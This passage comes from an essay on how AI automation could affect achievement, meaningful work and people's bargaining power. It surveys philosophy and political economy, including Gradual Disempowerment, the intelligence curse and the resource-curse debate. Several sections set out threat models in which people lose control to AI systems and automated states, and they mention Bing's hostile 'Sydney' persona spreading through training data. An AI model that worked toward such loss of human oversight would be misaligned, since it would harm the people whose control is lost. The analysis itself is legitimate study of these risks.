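John Danaher, whose case against jobs appeared earlier, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm begin their argument with Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion of the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to the AI program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became the best human player.

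Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine does harm and no person is clearly to blame. Danaher and Nyholm, who judge an achievement by four conditions, use *achievement gap* for the reverse case, in which something goes well and no person deserves much praise for it. For example, an engineer who used to plan the town's water mains and now services the machine that plans them may deserve little praise for a good plan.

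The first issue is the value of what the engineer produces. She used to plan the whole network, and now she keeps a machine working. Danaher and Nyholm compare such workers to a touring musician's road crew, whose tasks are necessary for the show but worth less than the performance. The comparison is harsh, as they partly recognise when they allow that a team may share an achievement if each member's task is essential to it. The engineer's task may well be essential.

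She must also contribute significantly to the result, and not by luck. A lottery winner helps cause his own fortune by buying a ticket, but he hasn't achieved it. When the machine works out which mains to replace, the engineer's efforts no longer explain why the plan is good. Supervising the machine restores only part of that connection. Even AlphaGo's designers, who built the program, were surprised by its winning moves.

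The third condition is cost, which includes time, effort and stress. People usually automate a task to reduce these, but automation sometimes adds to them in other ways. For example, a driver for a ride-hailing app may no longer have to look for passengers but have to drive longer hours to make a living. Danaher and Nyholm don't count this added hardship in automation's favour, because arbitrary hardship doesn't make an achievement greater.

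Automation threatens the last condition, voluntariness, the least. Most people already work because they need the money, and finishing a marathon is still quite an achievement for someone who was forced to run it. If machines supplied everyone's needs, people could choose their projects more freely than they do now.

Automation can take achievements away from a particular job, but people may not have fewer achievements overall. A clerk who no longer has to staple papers may get something harder and more useful to do, and working out an easier way to do a job can itself be an achievement. A net loss is more likely as machines get closer to doing everything better than people, because the clerk would have fewer useful tasks to move on to. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people could then look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects.

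### From agents to recipients

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argues more broadly that robots will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents, and so reduce them to moral patients. A *moral agent* is someone who can act responsibly and answer for what she does, and a *moral patient* is someone whom others can treat well or badly. Adults are normally both, while a baby is only a patient. Danaher thinks reducing people to patients would undermine liberal democracies, because their values presuppose people who can and will take responsibility.

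In a short reply, *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, Chan (2020) says that Danaher needs to defend the assumptions that AI will otherwise be friendly or at least neutral and that people will rely on it too much. The three towns example includes the first assumption, just as Mill's included good government. The second is an open question, because people don't hand over everything they could. Many still cook when they could afford to order in, so Danaher's argument needs some reason to expect them to treat responsibility differently. One possible reason is that responsibility is often unpleasant, as when someone has to explain to their neighbours why the water made them ill.

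Rousse fears that people will lose the skills of caring. Stuart Russell's remedy for enfeeblement is a culture that values autonomy, agency and ability. Rousse considers this only a helpful start, and he names each of the four skills and describes it further.

*Receptivity* comes before any thought of usefulness, as when people fall in love. Rousse thinks that a system which removes every difficulty and offers a menu of options, as dating apps do, leaves less room for receptivity. His examples of *linguistic articulation* include the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise and organise against something they had long put up with. *Commitment under uncertainty* has to allow for changes in oneself, since nobody can be sure of wanting the same things in ten years. Revising a commitment without dropping it takes skill. *Conscientious coordination* is his name for the requests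 and promises that a water board depends on.

Rousse argues that the need for practice never ends, because there is always more to do for anything one cares about. If a machine settles every ambiguity and picks the best option, people lose the chance to practise. He would judge an AI system by whether it gives people such chances or takes them away.

Rousse's account is weakest on articulation. He says that people who let AI draft their messages and arguments cut the link between a vague concern and a real commitment. But most women who used the words "sexual harassment" hadn't coined them, and borrowing the phrase made their commitment stronger. A resident who can tell that the water tastes wrong but writes badly might get further with a machine's draft than with her own, though it probably matters whether she recognises the draft as what she meant. Rousse also admits that caring in his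 sense is morally neutral, and that members of a drug cartel care a great deal in this sense. His four skills might be necessary for acting on things that matter, but people also need to judge which things matter.

### Catholic teaching on work

The Catholic Church has long taught that work matters partly because of what it does for the worker. Pope Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended industrial workers' claims to a just wage and their right to form associations. John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* (1981) distinguishes work in the *objective* sense, which includes tools, techniques and products, from work in the *subjective* sense, which concerns the person who plans, decides and acts. A machine could take over everything on the objective side, but John Paul II held that the value of work comes mainly from the subjective side, because a person develops as a human being by working. He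 called technology an ally that can become almost an enemy when it deprives workers of satisfaction, creativity and responsibility.

In this teaching, "work" covers many kinds of manual and intellectual activity, paid or unpaid, including bringing up children, so the governing town's volunteers are working. The encyclical also says that society has a duty to support people who are unemployed, so it doesn't object to provision.

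The idea that the worker matters more than the product doesn't justify the signing town's practice of paying people to sign reports that nobody reads, because work in the subjective sense involves planning and deciding, and the signers do neither.

The Vatican has since applied this teaching to AI. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two of its departments published a note on artificial and human intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that AI often makes workers adapt to the machine's pace and can leave them with less skill and under more surveillance. It also repeats Francis's view that technological progress should not increasingly replace human work. That May, the newly elected Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. A year later he issued *Magnifica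 Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, a date that connects the Church's concern about AI with its concern about factories in 1891.

Some of the teaching depends on faith. John Paul II believed that people who work share in God's activity as creator, and an atheist has no reason to agree. But she can accept the distinction between what work produces and what it does for the person doing it. She would then need another reason to think that cooking, friendship and surfing couldn't develop a person as well as work does.

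### Is the view elitist?

Philosophers who praise the active life have often had a small group of people in mind. Aristotle defended slavery and thought that craftsmen lacked the leisure for virtue. Mill proposed extra votes for the educated and did not extend his case for representative government to India. Someone who would rather spend their days surfing may suspect that "things that matter" are just the things professors and politicians like doing.

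The view doesn't depend on their prejudices, though. Mill himself placed most of his hopes in ordinary people doing small public jobs, and he complained that Parliament never looked at a question from a working man's point of view. The Cosmos Institute describes greatness as the full exercise of the capacity people use in everyday judgments. Difficulty also varies from person to person, so a man who learns to speak again after a stroke may achieve more than an orator.

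The wish to be useful extends beyond an elite. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, cites a survey by the AI company Anthropic of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64% said they were worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. She also cites a poll in which Americans strongly preferred a policy of creating good-paying jobs to one of direct income support. Teslo takes this as evidence that people want agency, status and belonging, as well as money. The poll doesn't quite show that, because people may also expect a good-paying job to provide more money than a government payment and to be harder for the next government to cut. It does suggest that many people with no background in philosophy dislike the idea of living on support.

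Part of the charge still stands, because anyone who holds this view must say that some contented people would have better lives if they did more, including some who disagree. Although every theory of well-being implies that someone is wrong about his own life, this one implies that a whole town is.

### Does the view prize toil?

Bertrand Russell blamed the belief in the virtue of work on people who lived off the work of others. Mill had taken a partly similar view in an 1850 reply to the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who had praised labour and defended forcing Black West Indians to do it. Mill wrote that there is "nothing laudable in work for work's sake." He describes active people as trying to change their circumstances, which might well include inventing a machine to dig for them.

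Bradford's account is more exposed to the charge because it makes difficulty part of what an achievement is. Effort may have some value even in surgery, but it can't justify making other people worse off. A surgeon clearly shouldn't refuse a tool that makes an operation easier, since the patient's safety matters far more than the surgeon's achievement. This leaves more room for difficulty in climbing and chess than in surgery or water treatment.

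Deciding, unlike digging, doesn't have to be hard work. The governing town's board can choose between new pipes and a reservoir in an evening. But a board with real power can get things wrong. It might build the reservoir first and leave lead in the old quarter's water for two more years, when a machine would have replaced the pipes first. Teslo says that even the promise of curing disease would not be worth permanently downgrading most people's existence. Someone with cancer might disagree, and so might a family in the old quarter. Anyone who wants residents to decide things that matter has to say how much worse the water may get before the board should let the machine choose.

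## The case that people who are needed are safer

Families in the old quarter have a more practical reason to want seats on the water board. If nobody needs their consent, work or money, nobody has much reason to replace their lead pipes quickly. On this view, participation protects them. A resident who would rather surf than improve herself could accept this argument, because it concerns how others will treat her and makes no claim about how she ought to live.

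### How influence could drain away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence through ordinary competition, even if no machine ever rebelled. They think economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people take deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, but more because these systems have never been able to run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has yet been without it.

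People are both the economy's workers and its customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn wages, which let them buy coffee. If AI does their work more cheaply, they lose those wages. A firm that keeps people in charge out of loyalty loses business to one that doesn't, and a teenager who expects machines to take over a trade has less reason to learn it. People might still be richer than today, through shares or a basic income, while directing a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford even necessities.

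Their argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Customs and ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would usually die out with them. Many harmful customs survive, but this dependence on people has limited the harm. AI systems that write stories, recommend them and communicate with one another could spread ideas that do people no good. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, the conversations ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies now produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence for a loss of human culture. Sydney did little harm, as they acknowledge, and became famous because people enjoyed talking about it.

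States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to provide things in return, including schools and political rights. It also means that states rely on people to carry out orders. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can decide that a rule doesn't fit the family in front of her. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits and automated its police, army and offices would lose these checks, even if crime fell and services improved. Its citizens could still vote, but for politicians who relied on machines to interpret the law and work out how to change it.

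Influence between the economy, the state and the public can worsen problems as easily as correct them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing workers could do the same, then use the extra profit to gain more influence. Even a successful remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, nobody goes hungry, but the state no longer depends on its citizens' taxes and they now depend on its payments, which gives it new power over them. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses of human influence could reinforce one another until people can't reverse them, which they would count as an existential catastrophe. They support each link with history and economic reasoning, but they don't measure how strong any link is. They suggest measures that others could track, such as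 AI's share of GDP and the complexity of new laws.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those organisations' hold on power, through votes or revolt. Silicon Valley firms competed for programmers by offering free meals and laundry. States build schools and reliable courts partly because educated people with secure property produce more for the state to tax. If machines do the work, these investments no longer bring a return. Drago and Laine call this the *intelligence curse*, by analogy with the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with plentiful oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

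Even if parents always want human teachers, Drago and Laine argue, the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools, and parents without wages couldn't pay for them. They also expect the curse to be stronger than oil's. Oil states still need some people to pump and ship the oil, and rulers who expect it to run out have a reason to prepare their people for other work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely on taxing AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, the curse would be taking hold.

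Oil states treat their people very differently, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in Dhofar province. On this account, Omanis did well because their ruler had reason to fear them, even though they were not of much use to the oil industry.

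Drago and Laine doubt that this could continue. A ruler can go back to repression once the danger has passed, and one with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might never be in danger. They point out that weapons have shifted this balance before. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely.

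### Does oil income weaken democracy?

The analogy with oil depends on a claim that political scientists have disputed for a quarter of a century. Michael Ross's 2001 paper "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and several other differences. For a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the estimated reduction was about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support, pay for soldiers and police, and get rich without the educated workforce that might demand a say.

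But Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Something in a country's history might explain both its autocracy and its reliance on oil. An autocrat might also scare off other industries, leaving oil as the main source of income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised these objections in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data from 1800 to 2006 to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything about the country that stays the same. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic.

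Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies controlled most oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised their oil industries, and the money reached the rulers. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that from then on, autocracies with more oil were less likely to become democracies. This fits the theory, which is about the ruler's income, not the country's oil reserves. But anyone who divides the data after seeing the first result has some freedom to pick a date that suits their case.

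Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Many studies test whether oil lowers a country's democracy score, but the more important effect may be to keep in power an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen, which leaves the score unchanged. In 2014 the political scientist Anar Ahmadov pooled 29 studies and found a negative effect on democracy overall, which varied with region and institutions. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross still sees many unresolved puzzles and calls for new data.

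Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and a watchful press, before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. An established democracy might therefore also survive a large income from machines. But Norway is a weaker test of this than it looks, because oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue and the state still needs its citizens to work.

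Alaska is a closer test, since for decades oil paid for most of what the state government did. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put part of the oil royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The state abolished its income tax in 1980. Alaskans have still been able to defend their interests. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so. Alaskans also have protections that citizens of an independent oil state lack, including federal courts and the right to move to another state.

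### Farmers at the end of the canal

In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) study a much smaller society, the farmers who share an irrigation canal. Those near the source, the *head-enders*, can take water before it reaches the *tail-enders* further down. What stops the head-enders from taking nearly all of it?

In many Nepalese irrigation systems, tail-enders, the farmers farthest down the canal, traded their labour for water from the head-enders upstream. Farmers built the headworks, the structure that diverts the river into the canal, out of stones, branches and mud, and floods regularly washed it away. Suppose a full canal carries 100 units of water, but the head-enders can repair the headworks only well enough to get 40 by themselves. They gain from any agreement that leaves them more than 40, so the tail-enders can bargain for up to 60 in return for their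 labour. If an aid agency then builds permanent concrete headworks, the head-enders can get all 100 without help. The tail-enders have nothing to offer and get whatever is left over. In a wet month that may be plenty, so they might not notice that they have lost their bargaining power until the first dry spring.

The figures are invented, but Ostrom and Gardner found the pattern in data on more than a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal. The gap in water supply between head and tail was wider where the headworks were permanent. Systems that farmers ran themselves also tended to share water more evenly than those run by government agencies. But engineers may have built permanent headworks mainly on large canals or where officials were in charge, and either could have contributed to the unequal supply. Surveys of irrigation elsewhere find no simple relationship between inequality among farmers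 and how well they manage their water.

Still, the Nepalese evidence is closer to the three towns than the oil studies are, because nobody meant to harm the tail-enders. The agency wanted to spare everyone a tiresome job and give them more water, and it may well have succeeded on average. Tang and Ostrom say that large, technically sophisticated irrigation projects have usually cost more than planned and delivered less, and they recommend involving farmers in the daily running of the systems. An agency could also preserve the old bargain by asking farmers to repay part of the cost of the concrete, since the head-enders would then need the tail-enders' money, if not their labour.

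### Busy people without leverage

Suppose instead that the agency had worried about the tail-enders' morale and paid them to keep repairing the old stone headworks beside the new one. They would have kept their tools, wages and spring gathering, but they would have received no more water, because a strike would not have affected the head-enders.

This is the main objection to protecting people by keeping them in work. If machines don't need human labour, a job created to keep someone busy gives her no bargaining power, because nobody needs the work she could refuse to do. It may make her more dependent, since whoever pays for the job can abolish it. The signers in the signing town are in this position.

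Being needed makes people safer only if they can also refuse to work. Cotton planters in the American South relied entirely on enslaved people's labour, and used violence to stop them from withholding it. After the Black Death, when labour was scarce, English peasants gained higher wages, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe bound peasants to the land. The tail-enders could bargain because the head-enders wanted their work and couldn't force them to do it. However, people who can refuse may be safe for reasons that have nothing to do with work.

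### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers a reason to want protection even from a kind provider. Pettit thinks a slave whose gentle master never interferes with him is still plainly unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The common view that freedom means being left alone would count this slave as free. Pettit calls the slave's condition *domination*, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is used kindly or not at all. In a later book he discusses Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges nearly all her wishes but has the legal power to forbid almost anything, so she has what she wants as long as she keeps him in a good mood.

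Mill made a similar remark about a despot who allows his people many freedoms. Mill said they are still legally slaves if the despot can take those freedoms back at any moment, even if he is a prudent or indulgent master.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They see little sense in calling a slave whose master would never give an order as unfree as one whose master gives orders all day. Defenders of Pettit can reply that dependence changes people's behaviour long before anyone gives an order. Nora, for example, flatters and hides things. Residents of a town that relied on one company's goodwill for its water might hesitate to criticise the company in the local paper, even though an outsider would see no interference. However, Carter and Kramer can account for much of this, because on their view a person who has to flatter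 someone to avoid interference is already less free.

Pettit's argument supports checks on power more than it supports reliance on human labour. A planter dominates his slaves even though he depends on them. A retired woman whom nobody depends on may not be dominated by anyone, if she has rights that officials can't set aside and courts that will enforce them. The argument also applies most clearly when somebody is in charge. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might lose their influence to thousands of competing firms and machines, with nobody in charge.

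### Protection without labour

If labour no longer protects people, they need something else to bargain with or fall back on, and ownership is an obvious candidate. If every resident held a share in the waterworks, they would have a right to the profits from its machines. But a share protects its holder only if courts and police enforce it, and a dividend without a vote at the company meeting is closer to an allowance. Even rich owners can lose power. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners of old wealth can fall behind faster-growing rivals in this way, though the aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable.

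Votes protected Norwegians when the oil money arrived. They work because a government that loses an election leaves office, and it leaves partly because soldiers and officials would otherwise stop obeying it. A ruler whose security forces were machines might be able to ignore the result. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a subtler failure in which people keep their votes and formal authority, but institutions pursue whatever attracts attention, treat human deliberation as a burden and gradually lose the experts who could challenge a machine's recommendation. In his simulation, the loss of human control becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if there are procedures for contesting decisions. He chose the equations himself and did not use data on real institutions, so these dates illustrate how such a decline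 might work and are not a forecast.

A veto can be built into the machinery. The town could design its water system so that no valve can cut off a district until two elected residents turn their keys. Unlike in the signing town's ritual, withholding consent has an effect, because the valve stays open without the keys. The system needs the residents' consent but not their labour. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to sacrifice some efficiency, and the greater the loss, the more firms will gain by getting round the rules and the further a careful country will fall behind a careless one. They regard such limits mostly as a stopgap.

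People who can do without a provider depend less on others keeping their promises. A town with working wells and a crew that knows how to use them can refuse a bad contract, even if it couldn't manage on its own forever. Similarly, a trade union's strike fund lasts only a few weeks, but that is often long enough to make an employer negotiate. Maintaining the wells costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so someone will always propose cutting the expense.

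*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes another form of leverage that doesn't depend on labour. Markets and laws coordinate people only while those people accept them. When people think an arrangement is illegitimate, they resist it, get round it or withdraw, and it stops working. This is true of most institutions today, but it is less clear that it would still be true if people had nothing to withdraw. If residents of the receiving town decided that the waterworks was illegitimate, they could refuse its water, but this would harm them well before it disrupted the waterworks. Otherwise they could only obstruct it, and Drago and Laine's worry about surveillance and drones applies to obstruction.

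### Critics of gradual disempowerment

Some critics doubt that people will stop being needed. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems. If they are right, people will keep considerable leverage, because those who control the systems can refuse to go along. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate this work too, since people are too slow to supervise systems that make thousands of decisions a second. So far, use of AI in American workplaces is broad but shallow, which fits the slower picture but is weaker evidence about what will happen once machines supervise better than people do.

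Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts more of the premise but doubts the conclusion. Soon after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, he commented that the scenario seemed implausible to him if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what the people in charge of it intended. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power. Such systems could help, for example, by giving a resident expert advice on whether a proposed contract would leave the town helpless in twenty years, and what to do about it.

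Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that society can drift away from what people want even if each AI system loyally follows its instructions. A loyal adviser can help a resident use the bargaining power she has, but it can't give her more, and the owner of the waterworks has an adviser too. Greenblatt's objection is strongest early on, while people still have votes, savings and some useful work, because good advice could help them act before they lose these. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since their proposals include AI delegates that would represent individuals.

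Another common response is that some other institution will step in. In a follow-up essay, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" (2025), Kulveit complains that people pass the problem from one part of society to another. For example, someone who expects wages to collapse trusts the state to redistribute, without asking what will keep the state serving people's interests. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't prove that no institution would protect people. Pensioners are an encouraging case because they do little paid work, yet most rich democracies spend heavily on them, and politicians who propose to cut their pensions usually suffer politically. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners live among workers who love them, pay for them and expect to grow old themselves, whereas a society in which everyone was in effect a pensioner would have to rely on votes alone.

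## The case that chosen challenges can replace necessary work

Many pensioners fill their weeks with bowls, bridge and allotments. Nobody needs them to win at bridge, but they wouldn't want someone else to play for them. Some philosophers think everyone could live like this, and live well, once machines did the necessary work. In their view, the receiving town's residents can do without seats on the water board if they have a difficult pursuit they chose themselves.

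### What a game is

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, a goal that can be described without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the easiest ways to achieve it, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. She accepts the rules because she wants to play, and Suits calls this acceptance the *lusory attitude*. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, since he would use one if he could.

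Suits takes the side of the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer, against the ant, who worked. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his main argument against the ant. Prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only to get something better, such as survival, and they try to do so as rarely as possible. The goal of work is therefore a world without work, much as the goal of preventive medicine is a world without illness. In Suits's utopia, people have reached that world and can have a house by asking for one. The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2019) explains that some still build houses, as a game rather than a job, because carpentry and bricklaying take skill.

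Suits concludes that playing games is the ideal of human existence. This is hard to accept, because talking to an old friend over dinner is a good way to spend an evening and involves no obstacles. The book also ends with an uneasy vision, in which the Grasshopper sees utopians decide that a life of mere games isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones, and eventually they ban the machines, so that carpentry becomes necessary again. Suits evidently saw that some people would want their work to be necessary even if they had to make it necessary themselves.

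### Why difficulty might be good

In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas give different explanations of why playing a game well can be valuable when its goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, is worth nothing. Hurka argues that rules forbidding the easy methods make a good game difficult, and that difficulty is good in itself. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale, and tying a shoelace isn't an achievement at all unless a disability makes it hard.

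Hurka offers a deliberately artificial way of counting. A goal that someone reaches by more than luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber gets to a summit by setting up two camps, and each camp took two smaller feats, such as crossing a glacier and fixing a rope. The four small feats count 1 each, the camps 3 each and the summit 7, which makes 17. Seven unconnected feats would total only 7. The score doesn't depend on the value of standing on the summit. Oddly, a roundabout method scores higher than a direct one. This suits a game, but it also means that a council would score higher for mending a tap if the job required forty forms. Hurka can partly avoid this problem because he allows that repetitive steps may have little value.

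He thinks that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. A professional who plays golf only for the money gets the value of doing something difficult, but an amateur who loves golf because it is hard also gets the value of loving it. If machines supplied everything, nobody would need to play for money, so every golfer would be an amateur.

Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life*, a later article on their exchange, points out that both philosophers leave room for both goods. The difference in emphasis matters to bad players, because if Tasioulas is right, a man who loses at bridge every week and loves it already has most of what bridge can give him.

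Hurka also concedes that success in a game is less admirable than equally difficult success that does some good, so the chess champion Garry Kasparov deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela. People in Suits's utopia could go through the motions of farming or medicine, but if pressing a button would produce the food or cure the disease, they wouldn't be feeding or curing anyone. Hurka says such a world might still be better on balance than any world in which people's efforts are useful, but he thinks something real would be lost, and no choice of game would make up for it.

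### Utopias of games and artificial purposes

In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher argues that the end of jobs would be welcome and considers what people should do instead. One option is a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines to stay useful. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people take up low-stakes activities, including games. These activities don't have to involve virtual reality, so a village chess league would count. People could still make friends, master a craft and behave well or badly towards one another, but they would give up the ambition to solve the world's large problems.

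Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher's blog, sets out the philosopher Christopher Yorke's objection to a utopia of games. People can't sensibly aim at one without a clear idea of what the games would be, especially if they have to start designing them now, and nobody has that idea. People who lived for thousands of years might get tired of games like today's, and nobody could say whether very different games were worth wanting. One reply is that some games needn't end, such as a rally in which both players try to keep the ball in the air, or a storytelling game in which each player continues the story and the players revise the rules as they go. The objection also has less force for people with ordinary lifespans, since very few of them run out of things to learn in chess.

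Bostrom's proposals for a post-instrumental condition go beyond games. Hammerton describes Bostrom's idea of *artificial purpose*, in which AI designs absorbing tasks that make full use of people's abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* sorts Bostrom's suggestions by how much a person needs from a purpose for it not to feel like cheating.

| What the person demands | What Bostrom suggests |
|---|---|
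| More than artificially stimulated pleasure | Appreciating art and science |
| A chance of failing | Sports, games and mountaineering |
| Making a difference to somebody | Another person's pledge to be sad unless she succeeds |
| A purpose that nobody invented to keep her busy | Religious ritual, or an ancestor's wishes |

The purposes in the last row survive deep redundancy better than the others. A robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur. A machine could tend a grandmother's grave more neatly than her descendants do, but it couldn't fulfill her hope that they would remember her. In both cases it matters who does the thing as well as whether it gets done, which is also why the governing town's vote was hard to make redundant. But these purposes motivate only people who already feel bound by them. Astral Codex Ten adds that if superintelligent people could work out which religion was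 true, worship would feel like doing one's taxes, and religion might lose its hold.

A purpose of this kind may still not be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton explains that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people whose efforts are redundant can't do that. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things that already exist. He also argues that immense pleasure and beauty could compensate for some loss of meaning. As Hammerton notes, Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning, so a reader who doubts that they could compensate has little reason to change her mind.

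### Life among the Minds

*A few notes on The Culture*, by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, describes a fictional civilisation of thirty trillion people who live for three or four centuries without want, disease or compulsory work. AIs called Minds, which are vastly more capable than humans, run the ships and many of the artificial worlds. Human labour is "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby".

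Banks didn't think comfort would satisfy everyone. People hate to feel exploited, he writes, but they also hate to feel useless. So the Culture adjusts its factories to need as much supervision as its citizens want to provide. It steers megalomaniacs into very complicated games. It also has a section called Contact, which deals with other civilisations and tries to help the less fortunate ones. Few citizens join Contact, but the rest can feel useful through its work.

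Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who was among the first to warn that superintelligent machines could be catastrophic, criticised this arrangement in a series of essays around the start of 2009. *Amputation of Destiny* compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan to defeat a witch whom Aslan could have defeated without them. The Minds don't need the Culture's humans either, Yudkowsky writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed." He argues that the humans' games have no lasting consequences in their lives, and that good works can't justify those lives, because a Mind would do the same works better and faster and because a rescue is over once everyone is safe.

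Yudkowsky's remedy is either to keep superintelligences out of the setting in which people make their lives or to create people who wouldn't mind being overshadowed. He thinks people could still become more intelligent at a pace that suited them and decide later what other minds to create. But creating a sentient superintelligence is irreversible, and he thinks nobody should do it on their own authority.

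Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* explains how well-meant help can do harm. Help can be so reliable that people stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. It can also cut the connection between what people choose and what happens to them. Suppose a machine is meant to ensure that a woman has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the missing $250. Her work makes no difference to the total, because if she had idled, the machine would have given her the full million. Suppose instead that the machine gives her a flat million and leaves her alone. She ends up with $1,999,750, including $999,750 that she wouldn't have had without working. Yudkowsky favours the view that the second gift, though 4,000 times larger, interferes with her life less.

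A benevolent superintelligence should therefore not steer individual lives towards the results it thinks best. Yudkowsky suggests that it could instead give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly, but if something like a god were available, they would pray to it instead. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines the machine setting up such a world, fading into the background and finally vanishing when people no longer need it. He adds that he would have no right to program this preference into an AI, which should act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

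He makes an exception for urgent harms. He writes in *High Challenge* that if an alien superintelligence offered a cure for cancer, people should take it, because one patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of doing the research. By that standard, a machine should replace the old quarter's lead pipes at once and leave the residents to debate less harmful matters.

The exception makes withdrawal harder than it sounds. Unlike gravity, a rule that no child may drown works only if something watches the river, recognises a child and acts. The more suffering the rules prevent, the more they depend on an intelligence to apply them. If the superintelligence did vanish, people would have to stop anyone from building another.

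### Chess and Go after the machines won

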